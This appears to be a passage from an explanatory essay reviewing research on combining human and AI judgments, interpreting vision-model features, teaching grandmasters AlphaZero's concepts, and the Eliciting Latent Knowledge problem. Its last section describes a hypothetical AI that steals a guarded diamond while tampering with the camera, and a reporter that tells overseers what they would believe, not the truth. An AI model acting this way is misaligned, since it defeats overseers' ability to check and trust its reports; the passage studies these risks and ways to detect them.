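Weighing each judge's confidence is one way to settle a disagreement without another test. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, tested this with 1,200 photographs from 16 everyday categories, each distorted to four degrees. The 145 participants classified 200 pictures each and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five convolutional networks classified the same pictures, but the participants never saw the networks' answers. A statistical model then combined the answers, using each judge's confidence and typical mistakes.

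A person paired with a network was often more accurate than two people or two networks. The reason was that the scores the model inferred for each possible answer had a correlation of only about 0.4 between a person and a network, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. For two equally good judges, the model implies

strength of the pair = strength of one judge × √(2 / (1 + correlation))

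where strength means how far the right label's score stands out from the others, relative to the noise. With a correlation of 0.4, a second judge adds about 20 percent to the strength. With a correlation of 0.7, it adds about 8 percent.

These networks date from 2012 to 2017, and models whose mistakes are more human-like may add less. By the formula, a network whose correlation with a person rose to 0.7 would add no more than a second person of equal skill. Steyvers and colleagues point out that giving good advice and modelling human vision are therefore conflicting aims, because a network that advises people should be as independent of human judgment as possible.

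Including confidence also improved accuracy. On the most distorted pictures, pairs of one person and one network were right 74.8 percent of the time. Accuracy dropped to 73.8 percent when the model left out the people's confidence and to 70.1 percent when it left out the networks'. But these mixed pairs outperformed both pairs of people and pairs of networks only if the person and the network had fairly similar accuracy. AlexNet, the weakest network, sometimes helped a person less than another person did.

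Combining a person's judgments with a machine's needn't take much data. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, combined a person's answer with a network's probabilities and estimated the settings from as few as ten labelled pictures. The combination was consistently more accurate than either alone. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) reports the same advantage for teams of people and language models on two forecasting tests. Its researchers avoided using a machine that was far better than the people, because the people might then have had nothing to add.

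Confidence can fail to settle disagreements even when it is accurate on average. Suppose a network reports 90 percent confidence in every answer and is right 90 percent of the time. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, meaning that it matches its accuracy, but it doesn't show which answers are wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found something close to this in some of its datasets, where the AI was about equally confident in its right and wrong answers. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) notes that people's own confidence is often badly calibrated.

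Most of these results also come from combining answers by formula. In practice, a person usually reads the machine's advice before deciding, which can make their judgment less independent. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* observes that in many studies, AI advice helped people mainly because the AI was more accurate than they were. People could have done as well by always accepting the advice, so these studies don't show that they can tell good advice from bad. A hospital could at least preserve the radiologist's independence by recording their judgment before showing them the network's.

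### Looking inside the network

An attribution map could show a radiologist that a network relied on the corner of an X-ray rather than the lungs, but not which cue the network used there.

Feature-level methods try to identify the cue itself. A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers separate them with a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder learns a long list of features and rebuilds the first network's activity at each patch of the picture from only a few of them. Researchers can then look at the pictures that activate a feature most strongly and try to work out what it represents.

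Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested how well people understand such features in six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, had learned from labels. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, were foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. For each of 559 ImageNet photographs, the researchers picked the three features that mattered most to each model's answer.

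Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a feature, maps of where it was active, and an artificial picture made to activate it. In one task, they clicked on a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. In the other, they described the feature and rated their confidence. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from the 377 people who passed the quality checks.

On the clicking task, where chance is 50 and a perfect score is 100, ViT-B's features scored 86 and those of the four foundation models scored 71 to 80. People's descriptions of ViT-B's features also agreed more with one another and matched the pictures better. All four foundation models classify ImageNet photographs more accurately than ViT-B, so their greater capability had not made them easier to understand.

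Colin and colleagues then checked which properties of a model went with higher scores:

| Property of the model | Correlation with clicking score | Correlation with fit of descriptions | Correlation with agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Skill at dividing a picture into labelled regions | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Skill at grouping the parts of an object | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
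| Relying on the same regions as people | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Matching people's broad similarity judgments (THINGS) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Features confined to small regions | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

Only the correlations in the last two rows are statistically significant. The paper concludes that capability and interpretability are unrelated, with no trade-off between them, but six models are too few to support that. With so few models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 to be significant, so the negative correlations in the first two rows could reflect a real trade-off that the study was too small to confirm. The significant results are also uncertain, because the paper tests nine properties against three scores, and one or two of the 27 correlations might well look significant by chance. The correlation for small regions, however, holds on all three scores.

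The size of the gap also depends on the method. Scoring the same clicks against a different kind of attribution map reduced ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 from 6.4 points to 1.4. The features also captured only 71 to 90 percent of the variation in each model's activity, so a cue could lie in the part they left out.

Two of the results still matter for trust. Models that relied on the same regions as people were not clearly easier to understand, so a model may have a reassuring attribution map and still use a feature that nobody can interpret. People were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, although they agreed least about what those features were and located them least accurately. An explanation can therefore make people feel they understand a model when they don't.

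Looking inside a model is probably most useful for finding cues that people can recognise but hadn't thought to check. A feature that responds to chest tubes would be easy to name, and a doctor would know at once why the tubes were a poor sign of a collapsed lung. A feature that responds to traces of a particular hospital spread across the whole picture would be much harder to name. Colin and colleagues also warn that a model with understandable features can still fail under distribution shift.

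### Teaching people the machine's cues

If people could learn a machine's cue, they could check its judgments themselves. The best evidence that they can comes from chess. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself and became better than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its network, though it had never seen a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people lacked in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

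Researchers compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero rated best in a position with worse sequences it had evaluated. They then searched for a pattern of activity, in as few units as possible, that was stronger at every step of the best-rated sequence. They treated each pattern as a candidate concept and used the positions where it guided AlphaZero's choice as examples.

Many candidate concepts were useless or already familiar. To remove the useless ones, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept and checked whether it improved on new examples. To remove the familiar ones, they dropped any concept that patterns from human games could describe at least as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games.

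Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to find the best moves in puzzles based on 13 of the remaining concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions before trying new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
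| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25 to 47 percent. They improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero used a bishop to provoke a small pawn move that weakened the black king's defences. This made it worthwhile to give up the queen several moves later for a lasting advantage. The grandmaster had chosen a more natural bishop move, which didn't create this weakness.

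Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The grandmasters may have improved because the new puzzles were easier, or because they had learned to look for strange moves. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would help to show whether they had learned the concepts, but the study had none.

Chess is also a favourable case because a grandmaster can see the whole board and play out a line to find out why a move works. A radiologist can't do the same with a pattern too faint to see, though better contrast or magnification might reveal some. Where people can see a cue but don't notice it, the same kind of teaching could work without words. For example, doctors could study retinal photographs labelled with each patient's sex and then take a test on new ones.

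Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words for machine concepts, arguing that a familiar word leads people to assume a familiar meaning. If a hospital called a network's output "pneumonia-M" instead of "pneumonia", the new word would remind doctors that the network's category might include signs of where staff took the X-ray. A good new word would be general enough to use often but specific enough to be informative, like "fork" in chess.

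Hewitt and colleagues added a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent that word. One word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another produced more varied answers. A third stood for answers that the model itself rates as good. These experiments show that a new word can steer a language model, but they don't test whether people can learn a visual cue this way. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it.

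They also consider the objection that new words will be unnecessary because machine and human concepts will converge as models grow. They reply that adversarial examples will probably persist, and that superhuman machines will widen the gap between the two sets of concepts because people don't know how to do what such machines can do. The second reply isn't decisive, since a machine can outperform people by using familiar cues with less noise. But AlphaZero seems to be a real example of such a gap, because the grandmasters could see the whole board and still missed the ideas in its play.

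### When nobody can confirm the answer

The hardest case is an AI that detects something its overseers have no way to confirm. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault.

Part of the AI, the predictor, uses the camera's view and a possible series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the AI chooses its actions accordingly. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might end with the diamond gone and the camera altered to keep showing it, and the predicted video would still look good.

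To predict that video, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The problem is how to extract this information. An obvious approach is to train an additional part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from the predictor's internal activity. People would train it on simple situations where they are sure of the answer, including some with obvious tampering, and hope that its answers stayed truthful in complicated ones.

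Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would both do perfectly in this training. One translates what the predictor represents about the diamond into an answer. The other, called the human simulator, answers with what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video fools people, and the training contains no such cases with correct labels. The network that sorted stars from moons could likewise have learned either shape or position. If people mislabel even a few training videos, the human simulator fits the labels better, because it reproduces their mistakes.

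Adding cameras and other sensors would make deception harder, and the report recommends having many independent ones. But a clever enough plan might fool them all, and people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI. Giving the people who label the videos more time or better tools may also fail, because the reporter could learn to simulate those better-equipped people. The report also examines ways to adjust the training to favour honest reporters, but concludes that they are not enough.

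Later proposals try to separate the two reporters in other ways. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward a reporter for being sensitive to what is really happening, using pairs of situations that look identical on camera, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. A human simulator would answer the same way in both. However, a reporter might get the reward by basing its answers on some other hidden difference between the situations. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* instead proposes looking for unusual causes inside the model to tell whether it is predicting a diamond that is really safe or predicting tampering. An unusual cause may be harmless, though, and people need enough trustworthy examples to know what is usual.

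Teaching people what the AI has learned could also help, but *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes a gap between what a network can learn through training and what people could understand with similar computing resources. This fits the results of the grandmasters, who still missed about half of AlphaZero's moves after studying its solutions. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* concludes that when a system has learned something people don't know, there is no guaranteed way to recover it.

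Human-like perception might help with part of the problem. If the predictor represented the diamond as an object with a location, much as people do, the honest reporter's translation would be short and perhaps easier to learn. Researchers could also recognise the relevant features more easily, if the link Colin and colleagues found with people's broad similarity judgments holds up. But the reporter may not use the translation even if it is easy, because the human simulator would still pass the same training.

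An AI that judged the video as people do would also wrongly judge the diamond to be safe, and its agreement with them would make the mistake harder to notice. A scale under the pedestal would be more useful, because it could reveal that the diamond was gone even though the picture still looked right.
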